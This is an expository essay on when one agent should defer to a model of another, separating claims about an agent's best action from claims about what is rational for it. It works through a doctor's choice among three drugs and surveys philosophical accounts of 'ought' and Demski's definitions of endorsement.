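# Deferring to a modelled agent: claims about its best action and claims about what is rational for it

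## The question and a worked example

In epistemology and decision theory, deference means adopting another agent's opinion or choice on learning what it is. Patients defer to doctors, and most people defer to weather forecasters. Usually the other agent has stated the opinion or choice. But an agent can also learn a model of someone else, by watching them or by knowing where they get their information, and use it to work out what they would think or do without being told. How much of what the model implies should the first agent accept?

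Call the agents Alice and Bob. They may be people, firms or computer programs. Alice has learned a model of Bob that describes what he believes, what he wants and how he goes about choosing. From the model she can derive claims of two kinds. A best-action claim is a claim that some act would in fact turn out best by Bob's aims. A rationality claim is a claim that the act is the one Bob ought to choose, given his own beliefs or evidence and his aims. (Philosophers disagree about whether the beliefs or the evidence should count, but in the example below Bob's beliefs fit his evidence, so it makes no difference.)

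In ordinary speech, "Bob should do this" can express either claim, so the two are easy to confuse. A best-action claim depends on how the world is, while a rationality claim depends on Bob's information. Someone who knows more than Bob can accept that an action is rational for him and still be sure that it will go badly.

Alice needs a model that keeps Bob's beliefs about the world separate from her own. In an example from Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026), Bob thinks there is an orange on the table, and Alice can represent that belief while believing that there is an apple there. Quillien and Taylor Davies call this meta-representation, since Alice represents Bob's representation. She can also represent the probabilities Bob assigns while assigning different ones herself.

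### The doctor and the three drugs

The example takes two pieces of arithmetic. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that the agent does the act. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes conditioning on the act as a common way to calculate expected utility.

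Bob is a doctor with one patient and three drugs. The safe drug is certain to bring a partial cure, worth 80. Drug L brings a full cure, worth 100, if the patient has a certain gene, and does nothing, worth 0, if not. Drug R does the reverse, so it is worth 0 with the gene and 100 without it. Bob has no idea whether the patient has the gene, so his credence (degree of belief) that the patient does is 0.5. Drug L then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and so does drug R. The safe drug's is 80, so Bob ought to give it.

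He is also certain that it is not the best drug. If the patient has the gene, L would do better by 20, and if the patient lacks it, R would. Bob can't tell whether the patient has the gene, and the wrong choice between L and R would do worse by 80.

Now suppose he orders a test that comes back positive for 90% of patients with the gene and for 10% of those without it. The result is positive, so Bob's credence in the gene becomes (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. Drug L is now worth 90 in expectation, against 80 for the safe drug and 10 for R, so L is rational.

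| Bob's credence in the gene | Safe drug | Drug L | Drug R | Rational for Bob | Best in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no test) | 80 | 50 | 50 | Safe drug | L with the gene, R without |
| 0.7 | 80 | 70 | 30 | Safe drug | L with the gene, R without |
| 0.9 (positive test) | 80 | 90 | 10 | Drug L | L with the gene, R without |

The middle row shows that adding "probably" to a best-action claim does not turn it into a rationality claim. At a credence of 0.7, drug L is probably the best drug and the safe drug is certainly not the best, but the safe drug is still the rational choice. L overtakes it only above 0.8, and R only below 0.2, because the rational choice depends on how much Bob loses if he is wrong as well as how likely he is to be wrong.

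The case comes from ethics, where Donald Regan introduced its structure in 1980 and Frank Jackson made it famous in 1991 with an example about a doctor choosing among three drugs. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses a later version by Michael Zimmerman with harsher payoffs. Jill can give a drug that partly cures a patient's skin complaint, worth 40, or one of two others. On her evidence, each of those has an even chance of curing the patient completely, worth 50, or killing the patient, worth −100, so its expected value is −25. In fact, one of them would cure the patient. The version with the gene has lower stakes and gives Bob something to find out.

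Jackson concluded that the fact that an act would have the best results is "not in itself a guide to action", because the agent may have no access to that fact (quoted in Heydari Fard, 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). Zimmerman concludes that Jill has no obligation to give the drug that would in fact cure the patient. *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do* (2008) defends a compromise, on which people ought to do what has the most actual value but ought to try to do what has the most expected value. Smith thinks that Zimmerman's argument fails, though she agrees that the partial cure is the reasonable choice. They disagree mostly about the word "ought". None of them would have Jill gamble, and that agreement is enough for a model that predicts what she will do.

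### What Alice should expect Bob to do

Suppose first that Bob has run no test, and that Alice knows no more about the gene than he does. If she expects him to do whatever is best, she assigns probability one half to L, one half to R and zero to the safe drug. Bob then gives the safe drug. Alice can't learn from his choice by conditioning on it, because that would mean dividing by zero. She could have predicted the choice, since the model already contained all the information she needed.

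After the positive test, the mistake takes another form. Suppose Alice has seen the patient's full genome and knows that the gene is absent, so that L will do nothing and R would bring a full cure. She also knows that Bob has a positive result and cannot tell that it is false. She should predict that he will give L, but she should not believe that L is best. If she knew that he would run the test but not what the result would be, she should put 10% on his giving L and 90% on his giving R, since the test comes back positive for one in ten patients without the gene. To get these figures, she has to apply Bob's reasoning to his evidence. If she applied it to her own evidence, she would be certain that he would give R.

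With a good test, the two ways of predicting Bob mostly agree. Suppose Alice always knows the truth about the gene and watches Bob test and treat many patients. "Bob does what is best" will be right nine times in ten, and "Bob does what is rational on his evidence" will be right every time, so Alice may have to watch for a while to notice the difference. Without the test, the first rule is never right and the second still always is. If Alice learned her model only from cases where Bob was well informed, she could easily pick up the wrong rule, and she would discover the mistake when he was poorly informed.

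Researchers who build such models have generally tied action to belief. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes an observer who assumes that an agent's acts are approximately rational given its beliefs, meaning they lead efficiently to its goal "in the world that the agent believes it is in". The modelled agent is Boltzmann-rational, so it more often takes the acts that look better to it, and a parameter β sets how sharply it favours them. The probability that Bob gives each drug is then proportional to exp(β × expected utility). With β at 0.1, Bob gives the safe drug about 91% of the time before the test, and each risky drug about 4.5%. After the positive test, he gives L about 73% of the time and the safe drug about 27%. The second forecast is weaker because L leads by only 10 points, whereas the safe drug had led by 30. Both forecasts depend on Bob's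 credence about the gene, not on the gene itself.

Wording can still blur the two kinds of claim. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a system that infers mental states using automatically built models of agents. Its developers give a language model a person's goal and belief and have it judge whether an act is likely. Their instructions describe acts that don't fit the belief as very unlikely, except when the person's goal is to hinder others. Another prompt is about which act is "most possible" given the goal and belief, but it has the language model judge whether one act is "a better immediate action" than another. "Better" must mean better from the person's point of view, since the prompt contains nothing about the world apart from the goal, the belief and the list of acts. Anyone who took the answer as a best-action claim would make Alice's mistake about the safe drug.

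### Believing, predicting and acting

"Should Alice defer to the claim?" can mean at least three things. She might believe it. She might use it to predict what Bob will do. Or she might act on it herself, giving the drug that the claim favours if the patient were hers. These can come apart in more or less any combination:

- Bob has a positive test and Alice knows that the gene is absent. She believes that L is rational for Bob, and she predicts from this that he will give it. With the patient in her own care she would give R.
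- Nobody has run a test. Alice believes the best-action claim that the safe drug is not best, and she is right to. If she predicted from it she would rule out the very act that Bob is about to take, and if she acted on it she would be gambling with the patient.
- Bob has a positive test and Alice has no information of her own. Now everything lines up. She believes that L is rational for him, predicts that he will give it, and would give it herself.

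This last case is ordinary reliance on an expert, where deference looks most attractive, but it still matters which claim Alice accepts. If she accepts that L is rational for Bob, and knows how good his test is, her credence in the gene rises to 0.9. If she accepts that L is best, it rises to 1. The difference affects her choice if she can also take a fourth drug, one that Bob doesn't stock, worth 95 for certain. At 0.9 she should prefer the fourth drug to L, which is worth 90 to her. At 1 she should prefer L, which she now values at 100. Bob made no error and she modelled his reasoning correctly, but the stronger claim led her to a worse choice because it made her more certain of the gene than he was.

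Acting on a claim, unlike the other two, also requires that Alice and Bob want the same thing. If she were his rival, she could believe every claim the model yields about his best act and predict him perfectly, yet still have good reason to do something else.

### When the claim is advice

So far the claims have been about Bob's own act, which is the main case, but a model of Bob can also imply what he would tell Alice to do. Suppose that the patient is hers and Bob is a colleague. "Drug R would turn out best for your patient" is a best-action claim about Alice's act, and if Bob knows the result of a reliable genetic test, it is what she needs. "Given what you know, the safe drug is the one to give" is a rationality claim, and it tells her little she didn't already know, unless she had miscalculated. Best-action advice is not always more useful, though. If Bob knows nothing about the gene,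 he can still truly say that the safe drug isn't best, but Alice already knew that, and she should still give the safe drug.

Smith describes a case of advice that is harder to classify. Harry, a physician, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes but has no way to estimate their probabilities. The worst outcome is −30 if he does nothing, and −110 or −160 if he treats. A senior colleague reliably informs him that doing nothing would not maximise expected value, but does not pass on the figures behind this verdict, which Smith supposes might be −24 for doing nothing and 7 for the milder treatment. Smith holds that a conscientious Harry would believe his colleague and still do nothing, because he would not risk the patient losing the use of a hand. That rule may be too cautious, but the colleague did work out the verdict from probabilities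 that Harry never had. The advice is therefore not a claim about what will in fact turn out best, and not quite a claim about what was rational on the information Harry started with. Harry could have weighed the risk himself if he had been given the figures, but the verdict alone was not enough for him to act on.

### Three possible answers

Abram Demski comes close to posing the question directly in *Vingean Agency*, a LessWrong post. He considers an observer who thinks that another agent knows everything the observer knows, and possibly more. The observer has little need to track the other agent's beliefs separately, because the observer doesn't think the agent is mistaken about anything. If the agent wants cheese and turns left, the observer can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left. Demski's opposite extreme is an agent so simple that the observer can predict it completely.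 In the cases between these extremes, each knows something that the other doesn't. A commenter points out that another agent's beliefs can predictably differ from the observer's merely because the observer has seen evidence that the agent has not. Alice is in that position, because she has the genome in front of her and knows about Bob's false positive.

She has three broad options. She can accept the model's claims about Bob's best action, which makes most sense when he knows everything she knows and more. She can accept only its claims about what is rational for him, and use her own evidence to judge what is best. Or she can accept neither, and use the model only to predict what Bob will do, whether or not it is sensible.

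## What it can mean for an act to be rational for an agent

If Alice accepts only claims about what is rational for Bob, how much she accepts depends on what "rational" means, and philosophers disagree about that. The disagreement didn't show in the drug example because Bob's beliefs fitted his evidence. Suppose instead that he has run no test but has a hunch that makes him 90% sure the patient has the gene, when in fact the patient lacks it. Drug R would turn out best, but Bob's evidence supports the safe drug and his beliefs support drug L.

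### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Derek Parfit distinguished fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative readings of "Bob ought to do this". Many philosophers call the fact-relative ought "objective" and loosely call either of the others "subjective".

The claim that Bob ought to give L can be about the facts, his evidence or his beliefs. If Alice accepts it as a claim about the facts, she learns that the patient has the gene, since L is best only then. If it is about his evidence, she learns that his evidence makes the gene more than 80% likely, the threshold above which L is a better choice than the safe drug. If it is about his beliefs, she learns only that he is more than 80% confident that the patient has the gene, and his confidence may come from a hunch.

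Much of the argument over these readings concerns a case like the three drugs. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Parfit, who credits Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, and blocking the wrong one drowns everyone. If they block neither, one miner drowns. At even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine. So the rescuers should block neither, unless they become more than 90% sure where the miners are.

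If "ought" always meant the objective ought, it would be false that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open, because the best act is to block whichever shaft the miners are in. But the rescuers can't use the objective ought to decide what to do. G. E. Moore defended it by arguing that people can be justified in saying they ought to do what is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that the rescuers know for certain that leaving both shafts open is not best. They also describe a driver at a blind country crossing where there is very probably no car coming. Speeding through is very probably best, but it would still be wrong to tell the driver to do it.

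According to Allan Gibbard, objective oughts rank the outcomes but leave out how far apart they are. Suppose the safe drug were worth 40 instead of 80. Every best-action claim about Bob and every probability would stay the same, but the risky drugs, each worth 50 at even odds, would now beat the safe one.

If "ought" depends only on what the agent knows, advice is hard to make sense of. Suppose a rescuer concludes that they ought to block neither shaft, and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser is not talking about the rescuer's information, which supports leaving both shafts open. Claiming that the reply makes itself true by giving the rescuer new information raises two problems. The "No" would be out of place, since the two speakers would be talking about different bodies of evidence, and a rescuer who distrusted the adviser would not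 gain that information.

Giving "ought" two senses doesn't help much either, because the speakers still wouldn't be addressing the same question. Two senses also don't cover an adviser who knows more than the rescuer but not everything. In a variant of the case, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow, and so knows that only blocking A is sure to save nine. That advice matches neither the full facts nor the rescuer's evidence. Covering it would take a further sense, and Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion of oughts".

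Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a single "ought" that is always relative to some body of information. The rescuers agree that if the miners are in A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so by ordinary logic the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the decision to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and P to Q, fails for conditionals like these. Roughly, the "if" clause adds the miners' location to the information that the "ought" depends on, and the rescuers don't have that information. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, also starts from the information-dependence of "ought" and the failure of modus ponens, but offers a different theory of them.

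Alice could easily run into this problem. A model of Bob may well yield the claims "if the patient has the gene, Bob ought to give L" and "if not, he ought to give R", which both sound right. If she combines them with the fact that the patient either has the gene or doesn't, she will again expect Bob, who has run no test, to give a risky drug. To avoid this, she has to keep track of whose information each claim depends on.

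Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue that an agent can know that it objectively ought to do something and still be wrong to do it. If the rescuers objectively ought to block A, then they objectively ought to block a shaft, since blocking A is a way of doing that. The same is true of B. So the rescuers know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, but they still shouldn't block one. A reply, *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), denies that they ought to block a shaft just because they ought to block a particular one, since blocking a shaft might mean blocking the wrong one.

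### Coherence and reasons

A second dispute is whether rationality depends on how an agent's attitudes fit together or on how well the agent responds to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) calls the first structural rationality and the second substantive rationality. Someone who intends to shop today, believes that shopping requires getting on a bike now, and doesn't intend to get on the bike is structurally irrational. An observer can tell this without knowing anything about the shops, the bike or the person's evidence. Someone who stakes their life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational because there are strong reasons against the bet, even if all their attitudes fit together.

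Bob is coherent when he gives L, because he is 90% sure of the gene on a hunch, wants a cure, and knows what each drug does. If he gave the safe drug instead, he would be doing what his evidence supports but would be incoherent. He could restore coherence either by switching to L or by dropping the hunch. So on this account, Alice can conclude from "L is rational for Bob" that L fits his other attitudes, but not that he has any good reason to hold them.

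The same holds for aims. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that using a cleaver is the way to do it. If Jo doesn't intend to use a cleaver, Jo is incoherent, but Darwall denied that this gives Jo any reason to use one. He also treated maximising expected utility, given one's own credences and preferences, as a requirement of coherence. On that view, Alice's calculation from Bob's credences and payoffs is a test of coherence.

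John Broome holds that coherence is all there is to rationality. One argument for this starts from the idea that two agents with the same mental states must be equally rational. In Broome's example, Lois has a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she doesn't know it's there, so she isn't irrational if she eats. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord reply that rationality requires agents to respond only to the reasons they possess, roughly those that their evidence makes available. On this view, Lois may be rational to eat the fish, and rationality can still be a matter of responding to reasons.

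A false positive is like the salmonella case. If Bob has a positive result from the good test and no way to tell that it is wrong, L is rational for him on either account. The accounts differ when he misjudges his evidence. Suppose the test is worse than he thinks, and comes back positive for 70% of patients with the gene and 30% of those without it. His evidence then makes the gene 70% likely, but he is 90% sure because he thinks he has the good test. L is the coherent choice for him, but the reasons he possesses support the safe drug. If Alice accepts that L is rational in the sense of coherent, and treats this as information about the evidence, she will value L at 90 when she should value it at 70, and will pass up the safe drug because of Bob's mistake.

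Some philosophers doubt that the two accounts differ, because if a person's evidence consists of mental states, responding to it might itself be a kind of coherence among those states. Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction in *Which Reasons?*, and the doctor who overrates his test shows why that distinction is useful to Alice. His mental states are coherent, since he doesn't realise how weak the result is, but he is still wrong about what it supports.

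Kiesewetter keeps the distinction but explains incoherence in terms of reasons. On his view, attitudes are incoherent when, whatever the agent's situation, at least one of them must lack adequate support. That would let Alice infer from any incoherence in Bob that one of his attitudes was badly supported. But evidence may permit more than one credence. Suppose Bob's evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 that the gene is present, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 that it is absent. Bob could then hold 0.61 and 0.4, which are incoherent because they add up to more than 1, even though his evidence permits each. Alice would learn that he had made a mistake, but not that either credence was unreasonable.

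Responding to reasons may also take more than doing what they favour. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, Sylvan and Chang describe substantively rational agents as doing what the reasons they possess favour and being motivated by those reasons. Suppose Bob has a positive result and gives L because he likes its manufacturer. He has picked the right drug for his evidence, but he would have picked it whatever the result, so Alice can't learn anything about the test from his choice.

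The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that identifying rationality with coherence is much less popular among philosophers who study belief than among those who study action. Most philosophers who study belief think that a belief that ignores the evidence is irrational, however well it coheres with the agent's other beliefs. Alice could combine the two views by requiring that Bob's credence in the gene fit his evidence and that his choice cohere with that credence. This would give the evidence-relative ought again, and the hunch would no longer count in favour of L.

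### Doing what a better self would do, and taking its advice

Strandberg (2024) writes in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* that it is now common to explain rationality as responsiveness to reasons, whereas Michael Smith (not the Smith who wrote about Jill and Harry) explains reasons by what agents would want if they were fully rational.

Michael Smith built on Bernard Williams, who held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. Williams called such reasons internal. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, retells Williams's most famous example. A man wants a gin and tonic and wants to drink from the glass in front of him, which he believes contains gin but which contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, because he would no longer want to if he knew what it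 was.

Internal reasons therefore depend on the agent's own aims but not on the agent's false beliefs. The man with the petrol has no internal reason to drink it, even though he is coherent and, if a barman poured the drink, may be responding well to his evidence. Likewise, Bob has an internal reason to give R when his positive result is false. Peter Railton's account of a person's good, which Loeb (1995) quotes, also corrects the agent's information, since it appeals to what people would want for themselves if they were "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances. If Alice learns that a fully informed Bob would want his actual self to give R, she has in effect learned that R is best by his aims.

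The difficulty with asking what a perfected Bob would do is that he would already know whether the patient has the gene, so he would never order a test. The actual Bob has good reason to order one. He can expect 80 without a test and 90 after the good test, whichever way it comes out, so the test is worth up to 10 points to him. Philosophers call the mistake of ignoring this difference between the two Bobs the conditional fallacy.

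To deal with cases like this, defenders of internal reasons distinguish two models. On the example model, people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would do. On the advice model, which Michael Smith (1995) defended in *Internal Reasons*, they have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, given how they actually are. García Duque (2019), in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, quotes the story Smith used to separate the two models. A man has lost a game of squash so humiliatingly that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over and shake hands. But he isn't calm, and if he walks over he will hit the man, so a fully rational adviser would want him to smile politely and leave as soon as he can.

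Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, thinks the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. García Duque objects that a player who can deliberate at all can also shake hands, so the adviser can recommend doing so. Smith's case stipulates that this player can't control himself, though García Duque may be right about many losing players. Alice might learn from a good model of a particular person whether that person has such control.

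The difference matters when Alice models someone much more capable than she is. Suppose the patient is hers and everyone knows that the gene is present, but drug L now needs constant small dose adjustments. Bob would achieve the full cure 95% of the time and Alice 60%, and a failure is worth 0. In her place, Bob would give L. If Alice asks the model what Bob would do and copies him, her expected value is 60, whereas the safe drug would have given her 80. She needs to ask what he would advise her to do, given that she is less skilled at adjusting the dose.

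Knowing what Bob would choose for himself isn't enough to get good advice from the model, because the advice also depends on what Bob believes about Alice. If he thinks she would succeed 85% of the time, he will recommend L, and she will do worse by following his advice. His aims may also differ from hers, since he is a different person. Smith's adviser is a better version of the person being advised, and so starts from that person's concerns.

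Even a perfect adviser has to take some of Alice's limits as given and ignore others. On Tubert's version of the model, the adviser takes as given what the agent is capable of and the desires that don't rest on other desires, such as a craving for pickles. Desires that depend on a mistake, such as the desire to drink from the glass of petrol, don't count. The adviser also has the relevant information. This works for the squash player, but it doesn't explain why Bob should order a test. An adviser who knew that the gene was absent would just want him to give R. If the adviser had to treat Bob's ignorance as one of Bob's circumstances, the advice would move back towards what is rational on Bob's evidence.

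Another question is whether Alice must be able to understand the point of the advice. Philip Pettit and Smith count a reason as internal only if the agent can recognise and respond to it, and they allow for external reasons that the agent can't. Tubert argues that an adviser who takes the agent's capacities into account won't come up with any external reasons. This seems right about the squash player's temper. It is less clear what to say when Alice could act on Bob's recommendation by taking his word for it but could never understand his reasoning.

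### Criterion and procedure

So far "rational" has described the act, but it can also describe how an agent chooses the act. A criterion is a standard that sorts acts into rational and irrational ones, and a procedure is a method for choosing an act. Maximising expected utility can be either. An agent that accepts it as a criterion might do better by following a simpler rule if calculating expected utilities is slow or likely to go wrong.

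Suppose Bob is tired and, when he works out the choice himself after a positive test, confuses L with R one time in five. His expected value is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. His hospital's protocol is to give the safe drug unless two tests agree, and following it after one positive test yields 80. He should follow the protocol. But L is still worth 90 on his evidence, so a good procedure has led him to an act that fails the criterion.

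Suppose the model implies that Bob will follow the protocol and give the safe drug. If Alice takes this to mean that the safe drug maximises expected utility on his evidence, she will wrongly infer that the probability of the gene on his evidence is between 20% and 80%, when it is actually 90%. She needs to know which procedure he follows before she can infer what he knows from his choices.

The squash player's case is similar. Players who know their own tempers might adopt a rule of leaving the court straight after any bad defeat. The rule will sometimes keep a calm player from shaking hands, but that doesn't make it a bad rule. Academic philosophers usually offer causal and evidential decision theory, which differ over how to calculate expected utility, as criteria, so someone could accept either and still want an agent to follow some other procedure. Bob may also be unsure which criterion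 is correct, and he needs some procedure in the meantime.

### How close the two kinds of claim come

The table shows which drug each account favours when the patient lacks the gene. The internal-reasons column assumes an adviser with all the relevant information, and coherence is judged from Bob's current credences.

| Bob's situation | Facts | Internal reasons | Evidence, or reasons he possesses | Beliefs, or coherence |
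|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, credence 0.5 | R | R | Safe drug | Safe drug |
| False positive from the good test, credence 0.9 | R | R | L | L |
| No test, a hunch, credence 0.9 | R | R | Safe drug | L |

On the fact-relative reading, a rationality claim is a best-action claim. The internal-reasons reading is the next closest, since it keeps the agent's aims and abilities but corrects the agent's information. Alice can't work out either sort of claim from a model of Bob alone. She can learn from the model what he wants and believes, but to know that R is best she also has to know that the gene is absent. She can check from the model whether Bob's choice is coherent without knowing anything about the patient, so its coherence doesn't assure her that it will turn out well.

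Claims about what Bob's evidence supports lie in between, and how close they come to best-action claims depends on how good the evidence is. A small improvement in the evidence can make a large difference. For example, say half of patients have the gene, and a test for it is equally accurate for patients with and without it. If the test is right 79% of the time, the safe drug is rational after either result, so the rational drug is never the best one. If the test is right 81% of the time, Bob should follow the result, and the rational drug is the best one for 81% of patients.

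## Accepting an agent's claims about its best action

The case for accepting claims about Bob's best action starts from what it means to think he has an aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes being driven to an airport by a friend who knows the city. Suppose Alice is the passenger and Bob is the driver. She can't predict his turns, but she expects to arrive. If he turns left, she concludes that left is probably the way to the airport, and she would turn left too if she were driving. If she weren't willing to copy his turns, it's hard to see in what sense she would think he was heading for the airport.

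In 2023 Demski turned this idea into a series of definitions. In his account, Alice sees Bob as an agent with a certain aim if, were that aim her own, she would copy his choice once she learned it. He offers this as a formal account of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means interpreting something by treating it as having beliefs and aims.

Yudkowsky himself proposed measuring how much better the friend does than a baseline, such as a driver who turns at random. But Alice believes that the friend will reach the airport whichever turns the friend makes, so to get the baseline she has to set aside her belief that the friend is competent and keep the rest of her beliefs as they are. Demski doubts that any general method can do this without already specifying which part of the world is the agent. One reader replied that people do it easily, for instance when they admire a friend's skill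 by imagining what a typical person would have done. Even if they do, Demski's definition doesn't require this step, because it uses only Alice's actual beliefs.

### From beliefs to choices

The simplest of the definitions is about beliefs. Alice belief-endorses Bob about X if, for every credence p that he might have,

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = p") = p

Suppose Alice and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and then Bob looks at it. Alice now endorses his credence, but he doesn't endorse hers. Demski thinks this asymmetry is essential, because an agent that could endorse only opinions identical to its own could never improve. The formula uses quotation marks because Bob's credence is another fact about the world that Alice is unsure of. At first she treats it as a variable that changes with other things, and interpreting it as a credence about the coin is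 a further step.

The formula describes what Alice would believe on a supposition. Demski suggests using the word "deference" only for the change of mind when Alice actually learns Bob's opinion.

In the drug example, if Alice is uninformed but knows that Bob has the good test, she belief-endorses him about the gene. If his credence is 0.9, hers becomes 0.9. If his test is right only 70% of the time and he wrongly thinks it is the good one, her credence becomes 0.7 and she doesn't endorse him.

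Expectation endorsement extends this from propositions to quantities. For any quantity V, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital,

E_Alice(V | "E_Bob(V) = x") = x

where E is the expected value. Belief endorsement is the special case in which V is 1 if X is true and 0 if it isn't.

Expectations don't work well for choices. Suppose there is a prize behind one of three doors, and V is the number of the door. If Bob's expectation is 2, he may be sure that the prize is behind door 2, or he may have no idea where it is. So Demski introduces a choice function C, which takes an aim U and a set of options and returns the option that the agent picks given its beliefs. It may pick the option with the highest expected utility, but it doesn't have to. Alice endorses Bob's choice if, for every option a that he might pick,

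C_Alice(U, options | "C_Bob(U, options) = a") = a

Demski calls this selection endorsement when the value of an option depends only on the option itself. Suppose Alice wants a factor of 8,051 and can't find one. If Bob says 83, she will say 83 too. The definition doesn't require Alice to maximise expected utility perfectly, because with unlimited computing power she would already know the factors. She would then refuse to copy Bob whenever he made a mistake, so she wouldn't count him as looking for factors at all.

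Accepting an agent's claims about its best action is control endorsement when the value of an option also depends on the rest of the world, as the value of drug L depends on the patient's genes. A smart thermostat selects only "on" or "off", but whether "on" is the right setting depends on the temperature of the house. Demski takes control endorsement to be the intentional stance proper.

Control endorsement covers the earlier definitions as special cases. It becomes belief endorsement when the options are numbers between 0 and 1 that Bob can report as his credence, and the report is scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives an agent its best expected score for reporting its true credence. Control endorsement is easier to satisfy when the choices are coarser. Suppose Bob's test is right 85% of the time and he thinks it is right 90% of the time. After a positive result, he gives L. On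 learning this, Alice values L at 85, which still beats the safe drug at 80, so she copies him. But if she had to report a credence, she would report 0.85, not his 0.9.

So far U has been whatever aim Alice attributes to Bob. She can control-endorse a chess opponent, meaning that she would copy the opponent's moves if she were playing that side. "Absolute" endorsement is control endorsement where U is Alice's own utility function, so she would copy Bob's choice given her actual aims. Demski speculates that this might bear on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let others correct it. If Alice absolutely endorsed everything Bob did, she should not object to him rewriting her source code.

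### Best in expectation

If Alice does maximise expected utility, control endorsement means that for every option a that Bob might pick and every alternative b,

E_Alice(U(a) | Bob picks a) ≥ E_Alice(U(b) | Bob picks a)

Alice control-endorses Bob if she accepts that his act is the one she should expect to do best, given that he picked it. This is a best-action claim about expected results, so she doesn't have to accept that the act will do best. For instance, when nobody has run a test, she would copy Bob in giving the safe drug. She therefore control-endorses him as trying to cure the patient, even though they both know that it isn't the best drug.

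It isn't a rationality claim either, because the expectation is Alice's. If she has seen the genome and knows that Bob's positive result is false, she won't copy him when he gives L, even though L is rational for him. So she doesn't control-endorse him, and by Demski's definition she no longer sees him as an agent trying to cure the patient. That seems wrong, and a reader raised a similar objection about children, who are obviously agents even to adults who do everything better.

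Demski has two answers. The first is that children surprise him often enough in pursuing their own goals to pass the test as it stands. The second is that Alice can judge Bob using the beliefs she would have with less data or less time to think. Using the beliefs she held before seeing the genome, she would copy him. The second answer works for Bob, but it weakens what Alice accepts. She accepts only that L was the best bet on roughly the information Bob had, which is close to saying that L was rational for him. The position is strongest when Bob knows everything Alice knows, because she can then judge him using her current beliefs.

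### Ranking agents

Endorsement has no degrees, and an agent can qualify for it very easily when only one decision is considered. For example, an uninformed Alice would also copy a vending machine that stocked only the safe drug. Demski defines conditional endorsement to distinguish better choosers from worse ones. Alice endorses Carol given Bob if she would still make Carol's choice after learning both of their choices.

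Suppose Bob's test is right 90% of the time and Carol's independent test is right 99% of the time. If Bob gives L and Carol gives R, Alice's credence in the gene is (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.08. Drug R is then worth about 92 to her, so she follows Carol. She endorses Carol given Bob, but not the reverse, just as she endorses Bob given the vending machine, but not the machine given Bob.

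This looks like a ranking, and Demski expected the relation to be transitive, though he said that he hadn't checked. A reader then produced a counterexample. Alice has to match a hidden fair coin by playing 0 or 1. Three others have already played:

- Y looked at the coin and played the matching number, but gets it wrong 1/4 of the time.
- Z did the same, but gets it wrong only 1/100 of the time.
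- X played 1 if Z got it wrong and 0 otherwise.

If Alice sees what X and Y played, she follows Y, because X's play alone gives no information about the coin. If she sees what Y and Z played, she follows Z, because Z is right 33 times out of 34 when they disagree. If deference were transitive, she would also follow Z when she sees what X and Z played. But if X played 1, she knows that Z got it wrong, so she should play the opposite of what Z played.

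The reader adapted the example to credences. Let Y and Z each be wrong 1/4 of the time, independently, and let a further agent report a credence based on both their guesses. That agent's report is a better guide than Y's. But if Y and Z agreed on heads and X reveals that Z was wrong, then both were wrong, and Alice should be certain of tails however strongly the report favours heads. (The reader has the agent report 15/16 when Y and Z agree on heads. By Bayes' theorem it should be 9/10, but the example still works.)

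X never tries to match the coin, yet X's play makes Alice stop following Z. So conditional endorsement measures both how good an agent's choice is and how that choice interacts, as evidence, with another agent's. Demski wondered whether some other measure of relative endorsement would be transitive. Without such a measure, "Alice trusts Carol more than Bob" can be true of that pair even if the agents have no overall ranking by merit.

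### Handing over every decision

Belief endorsement has an older relative. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, about people's opinions of their own future opinions:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r

Demski studies a relation that may or may not hold between two agents, whereas van Fraassen was stating a requirement of rationality. Van Fraassen (1995) later wrote that the critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. Philosophers have applied principles of the same form to experts and to evidence, but no one can satisfy these principles towards a modest agent, which is one that is not certain that its own opinions are the rational ones.

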